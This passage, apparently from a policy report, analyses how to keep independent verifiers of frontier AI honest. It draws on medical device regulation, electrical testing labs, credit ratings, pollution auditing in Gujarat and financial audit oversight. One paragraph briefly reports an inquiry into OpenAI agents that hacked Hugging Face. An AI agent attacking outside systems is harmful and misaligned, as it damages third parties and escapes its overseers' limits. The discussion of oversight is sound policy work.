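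An undercover investigation provides more direct evidence of verdict shopping. *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (Cohen, 2012) describes how journalists posed as the makers of an artificial hip that did not exist. Its specifications resembled those of a real model recalled for poisoning patients with metal debris. The journalists approached several notified bodies and found one in Slovakia that was prepared to approve the hip. That body's certificate alone would have let them sell it across the EU. The investigation shows that a strict notified body in Germany could not protect German patients from a lenient one elsewhere, though it does not show how often real manufacturers sought out lenient bodies.

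*Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) compares the two systems using 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received European approval between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 devices approved first or only in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 approved first in the United States. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as device type, company size and time since approval, devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2.

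The difference is large, but the number of verifiers is only one possible reason for it. The two systems also applied different standards. European rules required a device to be safe and to perform as the manufacturer intended. For the riskiest new devices, the FDA also required evidence, usually from clinical trials, that patients would benefit. A single European agency applying the European standard might have approved many of the same products. Manufacturers may also have launched their least proven devices in Europe first because it required less evidence. Some problems then appeared in European patients before the FDA had to decide, so the FDA could learn from them.

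The FDA is not always strict either. It clears most of the devices it reviews on the grounds that they are similar to ones already on sale, usually without new clinical trials. One of the metal hips that DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled worldwide in 2010 had reached American patients this way. American caution also delays useful products. Of the 206 devices in the study that both systems approved, 129 reached Europe first. Counts of alerts and recalls reflect the harm from devices that should not have been approved, but not the harm to patients who would have benefited from a device they could not yet get.

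After the PIP scandal, the EU kept its competing notified bodies but made it harder to become one. A 2017 law required every existing body to reapply, and European experts joined the national authorities in assessing them. More than 50 bodies had worked under the old rules, but only about 20 had qualified under the new ones when the law took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers also needed new certificates for products that had been on sale for years. By October 2022 they had submitted about 8,000 applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. Hospitals and doctors warned that manufacturers would withdraw devices that patients needed. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and the end of 2028 for others.

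The shortage probably reduced verdict shopping, since a notified body with a long queue doesn't need to please clients. But it also made the tougher rules hard to enforce on time. If a government requires certificates before it has enough competent verifiers, it will face pressure to extend the deadline, whether it has licensed one verifier or twenty.

### Why electrical testing has avoided a similar scandal

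American electrical safety testing has moved from a near-monopoly towards competition without any known scandal on the scale of PIP. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in 1894 with support from insurers, dominated the field for most of the twentieth century. Federal workplace rules named UL and Factory Mutual as laboratories whose approval counted. After a smaller competitor, MET Laboratories, challenged this in court, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) opened the work in 1988 to any laboratory that met its criteria. OSHA now recognises about 20 laboratories, and manufacturers choose and pay their own.

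The main safeguard is probably that the laboratories do not set their own standards. They test against published ones, many of which come from a nonprofit affiliate of UL. A standard might limit how hot a part gets or how much current leaks through the casing, and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement. A laboratory can still do careless work, but it can't win a client by proposing an easier benchmark, as an IVO might under the FRONTIER Act. Recognised laboratories must also be independent of the manufacturers whose products they test, and must inspect factories to check that later units match the approved sample.

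Customers also have reasons to care about the test result, as they do with a kosher label but less so with an emissions certificate. A faulty appliance may burn down the buyer's house, and investigators can often trace a fire to a product that carries the laboratory's mark. Shops and insurers want to avoid the cost of such fires, and local electrical inspectors may refuse equipment without a recognised mark.

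Competition may still have lowered standards. A lenient laboratory might cause a few extra fires a year without anyone noticing, and a simple comparison of accidents before and after 1988 would mix the effect of competition with decades of product improvements. The absence of a scandal is encouraging but weaker evidence than the Chilean study's comparison of the same car at the same station.

Hoverboards, the self-balancing scooters that became popular in 2015, show that competing laboratories need a shared safety standard to certify products consistently. Some hoverboards caught fire because of faults in their batteries or electronics. Chargers and battery cells might carry a recognised mark, but no American safety standard covered the electrical system of the whole scooter. UL introduced one in early 2016, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission urged manufacturers to comply with it.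 That July, companies recalled about 500,000 hoverboards.

### The telecoms regulator and its test laboratories

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, had a different problem with its private testers. Some of the laboratories it recognised had ties to the Chinese government or to companies whose equipment the FCC had banned as a security risk. Before a company can sell a phone or wireless router in the United States, an FCC-recognised laboratory usually has to measure the device's radio emissions. A separate private certification body then reviews the results and approves the device on the FCC's behalf. The manufacturer chooses and pays both. The FCC estimated that laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of the electronics sold to Americans.

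In May 2025 the FCC adopted rules against what it called "bad labs". It will not recognise a laboratory, certification body or accreditation body if a prohibited organisation, such as a foreign adversary's government or a company on the FCC's security list, controls it or owns at least 10% of it. Applicants must also disclose anyone who owns 5% or more. In September 2025 the FCC began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories.

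The FCC acted because of who owned the laboratories, and did not have to show that any of them had falsified a test. The risk from ownership grows with the number of verifiers, since the regulator has to trace each one's owners and notice when they change. It matters more where verifiers see secrets, as they would at a frontier developer. Excluding a verifier is also harder when the market relies on it, as manufacturers did when they built their production schedules around nearby Chinese laboratories. The rules did not change who selects or pays the tester, so a manufacturer can still choose whichever remaining laboratory it prefers.

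## What keeps a verifier honest: payment, reputation, liability and the licence

A verifier that gives a false pass gains something now but risks losing future business if someone exposes it. A verifier that cares only about money will stay honest as long as *b* < *qV*, where *b* is the gain from the false pass, *q* is the chance of exposure, and *V* is the present value of the business it would then lose.

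A verifier's steady income of $4 million a year after costs is worth $40 million today at an interest rate of 10%. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being exposed and ending that income, it costs the verifier $2 million on average, so any larger gain from giving one is tempting. If competition halves the verifier's margin, the average loss falls to $1 million. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's threshold for needing an IVO takes in about $4.6 million a day, so it could afford to offer more than either amount to avoid a day's delay.

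A verifier may also give a false pass because a client threatens to leave. If the verifier has five equally valuable clients, each accounts for $8 million of its $40 million value. Refusing would lose it a fifth of its business for certain, while a false pass would lose it the whole business with probability *q*, so refusing is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above one in five. Higher fees don't change this threshold, because they raise the value of the client and the value of the whole business in the same proportion. With 100 equal clients, the threshold would fall to 1%. Fees can therefore protect a verifier against bribes, but a verifier with only a few clients needs either a high chance of exposure or clients that can't dismiss it.

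Many people who test AI models chose the work because they worry about the risks, and they would refuse to pass a dangerous model no matter how much they were paid. But a law that guarantees verifiers customers will also attract firms that care less about those risks.

### Why honest verifiers may need high fees

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a market in which reputation is a certifier's only protection against bribery. Sellers arrive one at a time, each with a single product. Buyers discover a product's true quality after they buy it, so a certifier that lies is always exposed, and buyers never trust it again.

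In the earlier example of products worth between $0 and $100, a certifier that publishes exact values charges $25 and earns an average of $12.50 per seller. Products without a certificate sell for $25, so the owner of a bad product would pay up to $75 for a false certificate that lets it sell for $100. The certifier will refuse only if its future business is worth at least $75, which is what it earns on average from six sellers.

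Now suppose the profit from each future seller counts for 10% less than the profit from the one before. A single certifier then has future business worth $112.50, so it stays honest. If two certifiers split the market equally, each has only $56.25 to lose, so both would take the bribe, and no fee would keep both honest.

Price competition still lowers fees in this model. Certifiers undercut one another until they reach the lowest fee at which buyers believe a certifier could resist bribes. Only a certifier with the whole market can resist bribes at that fee, so one certifier ends up with all the business. In the example, it charges about $13, roughly half what an unchallenged monopoly would charge but still well above its costs.

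Strausz also finds that honesty sometimes requires a fee higher than the one that maximises a monopoly's profit. A higher fee leaves better products uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified products and so reduces the gain from a false certificate. The effect is small in the example. At a fee of $25, the certifier needs future business worth 6 average sellers' profits to stay honest, and at $29 it needs about 5.8.

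The argument for a single certifier depends on several assumptions that fit AI badly:

- The certifier measures quality perfectly, and buyers always learn the truth soon afterwards. If they discovered only 5% of false certificates, the certifier in the example would need future business worth 120 average sellers' profits instead of six.
- Buyers can respond to a lie by ignoring the certifier from then on. If the law requires every developer to use the only verifier, developers have to keep paying it even after a scandal, unless the government replaces it.
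- Each seller appears only once, so it cannot threaten to take its future business elsewhere. A single verifier would remove this threat in AI, which is an advantage of monopoly that the model leaves out.

Strausz points out that the details of the bribery game could change without affecting the main result. But he accepts that the problem needs a more complicated theory if buyers or certifiers misjudge quality.

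The model also gives a reason to doubt some popular reforms. After the Enron scandal, in which the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved false accounts, Congress restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to audit clients. Strausz warns that this might make auditors easier to corrupt, because it reduces the future profits they would lose in a scandal. But lucrative consulting work can itself be the bribe, so a ban reduces both the temptation and the potential loss. An IVO that wanted to sell safety advice to the developers it assessed would raise the same problem.

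Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that less detailed verdicts can also reduce the temptation. If the certifier in the example reported only whether a product was worth more than $50, buyers would pay $75 for one that passed. A false pass would then be worth less than a false claim of top quality. That is an argument for pass/fail verdicts, although the public would learn less about how safe each system is.

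### What happened when Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

In July 1974 S&P stopped charging investors for corporate bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bond before and after S&P's switch. If a bond had become safer, Moody's rating should have risen too.

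S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose until the two no longer differed. They rose only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because the bond was likely to bring in higher fees or its credit quality was lower. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which cut the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

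This is good evidence that payment affects verdicts, since the agency and the bonds stayed the same while the customer changed. It doesn't show which set of ratings was more accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid.

Long relationships can make the problem worse. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer ties to an agency had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they gave the agency or to pressure it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. Changing AI verifiers often would waste what each had learned about a developer's systems, but the FRONTIER Act would let a developer keep the same IVO for ever.

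Charging the users of a verdict doesn't guarantee honesty either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An upgrade can let some investors hold a bond with less capital. Companies that buy access to AI models might similarly prefer a lenient verifier if strict safeguards made the models slower or less useful.

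The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers, concluding that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having the government sponsor ratings. It notes that even among mortgage securities and CDOs in the financial crisis, higher-rated products defaulted less often over ten years. The ratings therefore contained information, but investors had relied on an AAA rating to mean that default was very unlikely. An agency can rank products correctly and still rate all of them too highly. Similarly, a verifier could rank AI models correctly by danger but set the passing mark too low.

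### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules already included familiar safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for filing inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row.

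These safeguards did not work, because the regulator hardly checked the reports. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

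- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

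Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
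| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform didn't work by replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings vary between factories. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is because the regulator was far more likely to punish large violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded a limit by less than 50%. Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them, so they may achieve little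 under laws that attach no automatic consequence to an unfavourable AI report.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. But they introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though other things could have changed at the same time. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges doing the re-checks might have started to collude with the auditors.

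The package strengthened every part of the honesty condition. Random assignment stopped lenient auditors from winning repeat business, re-checks made exposure more likely, and better pay gave auditors more to lose. The market still had many verifiers, with 42 audit firms active in the first year and 34 in the second. Competing private verifiers can therefore be much more honest if clients neither choose nor pay them directly, and if someone checks their work.

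AI verification could copy parts of this. A second laboratory can repeat a test of how often a model gives dangerous help, much as a college can repeat a smoke reading. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order such repeats, but wouldn't require any to be done at random. A second laboratory couldn't settle within ten days whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

### Letting a public board choose the verifier

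Congress came close to having credit rating agencies assigned. Senator Al Franken proposed an amendment to the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law that would have created an independent board to choose which agency rated each structured product. The board would at first have assigned agencies at random, by lottery or another method, and later favoured those that performed well.

The rating agencies opposed the plan, and Congress weakened it. As Manns recounts, the final law ordered studies and told the SEC to adopt the plan unless it decided an alternative would better serve the public and investors. The Government Accountability Office described the options without recommending one. In December 2012 the SEC called for more study and proposed a discussion among experts. Issuers of structured products still choose their own agencies.

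Lobbying was only part of the reason. The SEC was already struggling to write the many other rules Dodd-Frank required, and there was no agreed way to measure a rating agency's accuracy. Manns argues that a lottery would give agencies work whether or not their ratings were good. Choosing agencies by performance would avoid this, but agencies might then copy one another, since an agency that makes the same mistake as everyone else doesn't fall behind.

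The experiment in Gujarat partly answers this objection, because a regulator can combine a lottery with rewards for accuracy when it can quickly repeat the measurements. A board for AI could do this for tests of models' capabilities and safeguards. For broader judgments about risk, it would have to rely on expert review of the verifier's reasoning. Manns's worry about copying would then apply, because verifiers might all settle on whatever the reviewers were known to like.

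A board would also have to decide how long each assignment lasts. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, as in financial auditing. The same is probably true of frontier AI. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer couldn't end early, would let the verifier learn the company's systems without worrying about dismissal.

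Even with only two or three IVOs, assigning them by lottery would prevent developers from rewarding the most lenient one. It would also limit the board's influence. If officials could choose freely and wanted American models released quickly, a strict IVO might fear losing assignments and would need to please officials instead of developers.

### Levies, public money and METR's free credits

Developers can still pay for verification if somebody else chooses the verifier. Manns notes that alternatives to the issuer-pays model of credit rating are based on the idea that the conflict of interest comes mainly from issuers choosing the agency, and that issuers or investors could still pay through a compulsory fee. A levy on AI developers could be based on their size, so that the amount wouldn't depend on the verdict or on which verifier was chosen.

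Large developers could afford the levy. If a thorough assessment cost $10 million a year and five developers needed one, the levy would have to raise $50 million a year. A developer just large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act spends more than $3 billion a year on AI, so an equal share of $10 million would be about 0.3% of its AI spending. The Act would already charge large developers a fee to fund a federal register, and Congress could extend that fee to pay for IVOs.

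Setting the right payment for each assessment would be harder. If it were too low, verifiers would cut corners, as the auditors in Gujarat did. If the fund covered whatever verifiers spent, they would have little reason to work efficiently. The government could use bids from several qualified verifiers to help estimate the cost, then pay a fixed price and reject work below the required standard.

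Taxpayers could pay instead, so that verifiers took no money from developers. But legislators who disliked the verifiers' findings could then cut their annual budgets. Public funding can also be too low. For example, according to Manns, the office the SEC created after the financial crisis to oversee rating agencies had about 25 staff and was chronically short of resources. A levy fixed in law would be a more stable source of funding.

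A verifier that takes no fee can still depend on the company it examines. METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, in line with its usual policy. But OpenAI provided the computing credits METR used, worth about $400,000, and chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July 2026. The activities that led to the breach had begun in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The inquiry also didn't cover earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

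OpenAI was generous within those limits. Redwood Research, whose researchers took part, reports that the company shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let the investigators use its models at unusually high rates to speed up their analysis. Both organisations were open about the limits, and nothing suggests that they softened their findings. But an evaluator that can work only by invitation has a reason to avoid offending the company that invites it, because it could lose future business, including access to the next incident.

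A law can reduce this dependence by giving verifiers a right of access. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs demand the records they reasonably need. A law could also require developers to provide computing power for tests, and let the verifier or the government set the dates and scope of an inquiry.

A verifier's shareholders can also create a conflict of interest. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied the two investors that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which these investors held important stakes, especially when the stakes were large and long-standing. An investment fund that owned shares in both an IVO and an AI developer could create the same conflict. Rules on independence therefore need to cover a verifier's owners as well as its fees.

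### Insurers with their own money at stake

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in AI Frontiers that AI developers should instead be required to carry liability insurance, with insurers doing the verifying. An insurer could hire its own specialists or an independent evaluator. Competition would reward accuracy, because an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money on claims and one that overestimated it would lose the client to a cheaper rival. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge which models are safe.

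An insurer that verifies the AI systems it covers has a financial reason to be honest even if nobody would expose a false pass, because it pays whenever the developer is liable for an insured accident. Insurers have often acted as inspectors, setting up inspection systems for steam boilers and making aviation cover depend on an aircraft's condition and the pilot's qualifications. Weil argues that AI's short accident history need not prevent insurance, since insurers covered the first satellites and nuclear reactors with none.

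The proposal works less well for the worst catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a policy covers up to $5 billion, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost $500 billion. Society's average loss is $500 million a year, but the insurer's is only $5 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would save society ten times its cost. But it would lower the developer's premium by at most about $5 million a year, so the developer would have little financial reason to pay for it.

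Weil accepts this limit. He writes that for such extreme risks, insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Verdict shopping could then return, because developers would choose their insurers, and an insurer that ignored the worst disasters could charge less at little risk to itself.

He suggests several ways to cover the gap. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage if any one of them caused a catastrophe, as owners of American nuclear reactors do. This would put more money at stake and give developers a reason to watch one another, although their combined wealth could still fall short of the damage. The government could also cover losses above a certain level, as it does for terrorism. That would help compensate victims, but it would help prevent a catastrophe only if the government charged riskier developers more. To do that, the government would have to assess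 the risk itself.

Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft and monitoring AI agents, reduce catastrophic risks as well. This is plausible for security and containment but less convincing for safeguards against biological weapons, because there may be no small claims before the first enormous one. Weil wants public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect, and wants insurers to disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones.

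Insurance therefore suits serious risks whose losses an insurer could pay. These include some that count as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act, since its threshold for property damage is $1 billion. For disasters too large for an insurer to pay for, its verdict needs the same outside checks as any other verifier's.

### What liability and the licence add

Liability adds to what a dishonest verifier can lose. If the verifier worth $40 million could also lose $20 million of other assets in court, a 5% chance of exposure would deter gains of up to $3 million instead of $2 million. But a verifier can't lose more than it owns, so even unlimited liability would be a modest deterrent for a small firm. Liability might also encourage verifiers to keep few assets.

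The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this pressure by making IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since few careful organisations would enter a market in which one honest mistake could ruin them, and those that did might reject safe models to protect themselves. But the bill goes too far by protecting careless verifiers too. Lawsuits can also help expose careless verification, because they give injured people a way to obtain a verifier's internal records.

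Congress could limit the damages instead of abolishing them. Manns favours private lawsuits against grossly negligent rating agencies, with a cap on damages. For AI, the law could also require each IVO to deposit a bond that it would forfeit for gross negligence. A $50 million bond would raise the limit in the example from $2 million to $4.5 million, and the money would be available even if the IVO had no other assets. But small organisations might struggle to raise the money, so a large bond would tend to reduce the number of IVOs.

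Verifiers with enough bargaining power may also escape liability. Dodd-Frank exposed rating agencies to greater legal risk when their ratings appeared in the official documents for new asset-backed securities. The SEC soon stopped requiring issuers to include the ratings because it feared disrupting credit markets. The government didn't sue a rating agency over the financial crisis until February 2013, when the Justice Department accused S&P of fraud under a rarely used banking law. S&P settled in 2015 for about $1.4 billion, but a rating agency's managers in 2006 would have had little reason to expect such a suit.

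The threat of losing a licence is potentially stronger, because it puts the whole business at risk. The regulator can revoke a licence for poor work without waiting for a catastrophe or a lawsuit. But the threat is weaker if the regulator is reluctant to use it. In the original example, if the regulator would revoke the licence in only half of the cases it discovered, and clients would otherwise stay, the verifier would turn down gains of up to $1 million rather than $2 million.

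Regulators may find it easiest to punish the verifiers they need least. Manns notes that the SEC's most significant enforcement action against a rating agency after the financial crisis was an attempt to suspend Egan-Jones, the smallest, for allegedly misstating its experience and internal controls in a 2008 application. Egan-Jones's co-founder had been a prominent critic of the SEC. The case may have had merit, but suspending S&P or Moody's would have been far more disruptive.

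An AI regulator with two or three IVOs would face the same difficulty, and one with a single IVO would face a greater one. Smaller penalties would be easier to use. The regulator could fine an IVO, make it repay its fee, or stop it from taking new clients for a year. It could also bar the person who signed a bad report from signing others, which would put that person's career at risk without closing a verifier that the government could not easily replace. The FRONTIER Act would require a senior official at the IVO to certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing important, so the government would know whom to hold responsible.

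## How financial auditing shrank to a few firms, and what public inspection changed

A regulator's threat to revoke a verifier's licence is more credible when the verifier's clients can switch to another one. In American financial auditing, large companies mostly lack that option, though small ones have it. No law limits the number of auditors, and GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) counted 434 American accounting firms that audited at least one listed company in 2006. Yet four firms audited 98% of the listed companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. These "Big Four" are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

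### From eight firms to four

In the 1980s there were eight such firms. Two mergers in 1989 left six, and a third in 1998 left five. Partners involved told GAO that their clients were growing and expanding abroad, and that merging was the quickest way to gain offices in more countries and specialists in more industries (*Public Accounting Firms*, 2003). A larger firm could also spread the cost of technology and training over more clients. Some firms merged partly to keep up with rivals that had already merged.

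The fifth firm, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002. Its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in March the Justice Department charged the firm with obstructing justice. Clients began leaving before the trial, because investors were unlikely to trust accounts signed by a firm facing criminal charges. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to revive the firm.

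Andersen's clients left within months, which showed that even a famous verifier can lose its whole business quickly. Their departure did little to help new competitors, because only 13% of them switched to a firm outside the Big Four and the largest went to the Big Four. By 2003 those four firms audited the companies that made 99% of all sales by US listed companies.

### Why a fifth firm has not appeared

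Auditing a multinational takes many people in many countries. In 2003 the Big Four had, on average, almost three times as many partners worldwide as the next three firms, and over five times as many other professional staff. GAO simulated mergers between smaller firms and found that the combined firms would still lack the resources to compete much for the largest clients.

Growing is also difficult because accounting firms are partnerships, which limits how much they can raise from outside investors. Banks and investors know the Big Four and hesitate to recommend anyone else. A firm that takes on a huge client risks a huge lawsuit if the client fails. Many of the smaller firms told GAO that this risk, and the cost of insuring against it, made other kinds of growth more attractive. By 2008, over 70% of the smaller firms in GAO's survey were not trying to win large clients.

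A company may also have fewer than four audit firms to choose from. If it wants to replace its auditor, it may find that one of the other three is disqualified because it designs the company's computer systems, and that another lacks specialists in the company's industry, which leaves only one. In the 2008 survey, 82% of large companies said they had three or fewer choices, and about 60% thought there was too little competition. However, GAO did not find that concentration had raised fees much.

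Small companies, by contrast, moved away from the Big Four, whose share of listed companies with revenue below $100 million fell from 44% to 22% between 2002 and 2006. Most of the smallest companies were happy with their choice of auditor. The licensing rules were much the same for auditing large and small companies, so the difference came mainly from what the clients needed. Every developer that needs an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be a large, complicated client. A small verifier might do good work for a company that sells a medical chatbot and still lack the staff, security and computing power to assess a frontier developer.

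### Too few to close

GAO reported in 2008 that federal agencies were ready to limit the disruption if another large firm failed or merged. Prosecutors had already faced that risk in 2005, when KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. KPMG paid $456 million under an agreement that let it avoid a trial. A conviction could have destroyed the firm, as one had destroyed Andersen, leaving many large companies with only one or two auditors to choose from.

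Exposure therefore harms such a firm less than the honesty condition assumes. Clients can still leave a disgraced firm, but the firm has less reason to fear the government if it knows the government needs it.

Academics and business groups proposed several remedies, but GAO found that none had wide support. Splitting up the Big Four might leave firms too small to audit the largest companies well. Capping auditors' liability would make it less likely that a lawsuit destroyed a firm, but would also reduce the damages firms pay for careless work. Regulators could punish the responsible partners and spare the firm, but the firm would then have less reason to supervise its partners.

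### Whether fewer auditors do worse audits

A firm with few rivals may become complacent, but its clients also can't easily find a more lenient replacement. Researchers have found signs of both effects, usually by comparing American cities, because a few audit firms dominate some cities more than others.

Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, studied companies that would have missed analysts' profit forecasts without favourable accounting choices. If analysts expect a profit of $1.00 per share and a company is heading for $0.97, its managers can close the gap by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, unless the auditor objects. Between 2003 and 2009, such companies were more likely to reach the forecast in cities where a few audit firms dominated.

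Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) instead counted restatements, in which a company corrects accounts that its auditor had approved. They found more restatements where auditors faced more competition. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal control opinion shopping and audit market competition*, examined auditors' opinions on internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Some companies successfully shopped for clean opinions, mainly in competitive markets.

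These results conflict less than they seem to. Boone and colleagues measured small, favourable adjustments, many of which the rules allow, while restatements involve errors that somebody later had to correct. An auditor with a secure position might accept small adjustments out of complacency but still refuse to approve a serious error, because the client has no other auditor to turn to. Restatements are also an imperfect measure, since if a city's auditors are complacent, bad accounts there could go uncorrected.

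Other studies are mostly reassuring about concentration. Kallapur and colleagues, in *Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality*, agree with GAO that concentration is not currently a cause for concern. *Does audit market concentration harm the quality of audited earnings?* (2012) compared 42 countries and found better accounts where the Big Four held more of the market, but worse ones where one or two of the four dominated the others. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* suggests that the literature disagrees partly because competition is hard to measure directly. The number of firms in a market does not show how hard they compete for clients.

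In all of these markets, the client chose its auditor, so these markets can't show how several auditors would behave if someone else assigned them to clients, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

### How the audit inspector works

Until 2002 American accounting firms mainly inspected one another. A month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Andersen, announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte. Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, based on their market value, so auditors don't choose or pay for their inspections.

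A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it has at least 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years if it has fewer. It can fine firms and individuals, bar people from this work, or revoke a firm's registration.

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and some at random, then read part of the auditor's files for each. The most serious finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The client's accounts may still be correct, and the inspectors usually can't tell because they have no direct access to the client's managers or books. If they find weaknesses in how a firm controls the quality of its work, the PCAOB publishes these only if the firm hasn't fixed them within 12 months.

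An AI inspector that only read IVOs' files would have the same limitation. It could tell that an IVO had skipped a test, but it couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous without testing the model.

In 2022 inspectors found serious deficiencies in 40% of the audits they reviewed across all firms, a rate the PCAOB's chair at the time, Erica Williams, called "completely unacceptable", Fortune (2023) reported. The figures for the six largest firms have since fallen sharply, as Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, set out:

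| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

More competitors would not necessarily improve audits. BDO and Grant Thornton, the most obvious candidates to give large companies more choice, did much worse than the Big Four in inspections. Inspectors reviewed fewer than 30 audits at each in 2025, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap has lasted for three years.

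### A cheap auditor with hundreds of clients

BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, grew quickly by charging small listed companies low fees. According to the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022), inspectors found serious deficiencies in eight of the nine audits they reviewed in 2019 and in all ten they reviewed in 2021. Over the same period, the firm's listed clients rose from 80 to 168, while the partners in charge of their audits rose from three to four, which took the load from an average of about 27 clients per partner to 42.

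The SEC (2024) found that staff at the audit firm BF Borgers had copied files from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. They had also recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm's work appeared in more than 1,500 filings by 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least three-quarters of those filings relied on audits or reviews that broke the PCAOB's standards. In May 2024 the firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from auditing listed companies, without admitting or denying the findings.

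By then, more than four years after its first bad inspection, BF Borgers still had over 170 clients. Chris Vanover, a former PCAOB official, blames price competition and slow inspection reports in Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024). But faster reports might not have been enough. A small company that buys an audit only because the law requires one may want the cheapest audit, even from a firm with a poor inspection report. Publishing verifiers' records works only if the people who choose the verifier, or those who rely on its verdict, want a strict verifier.

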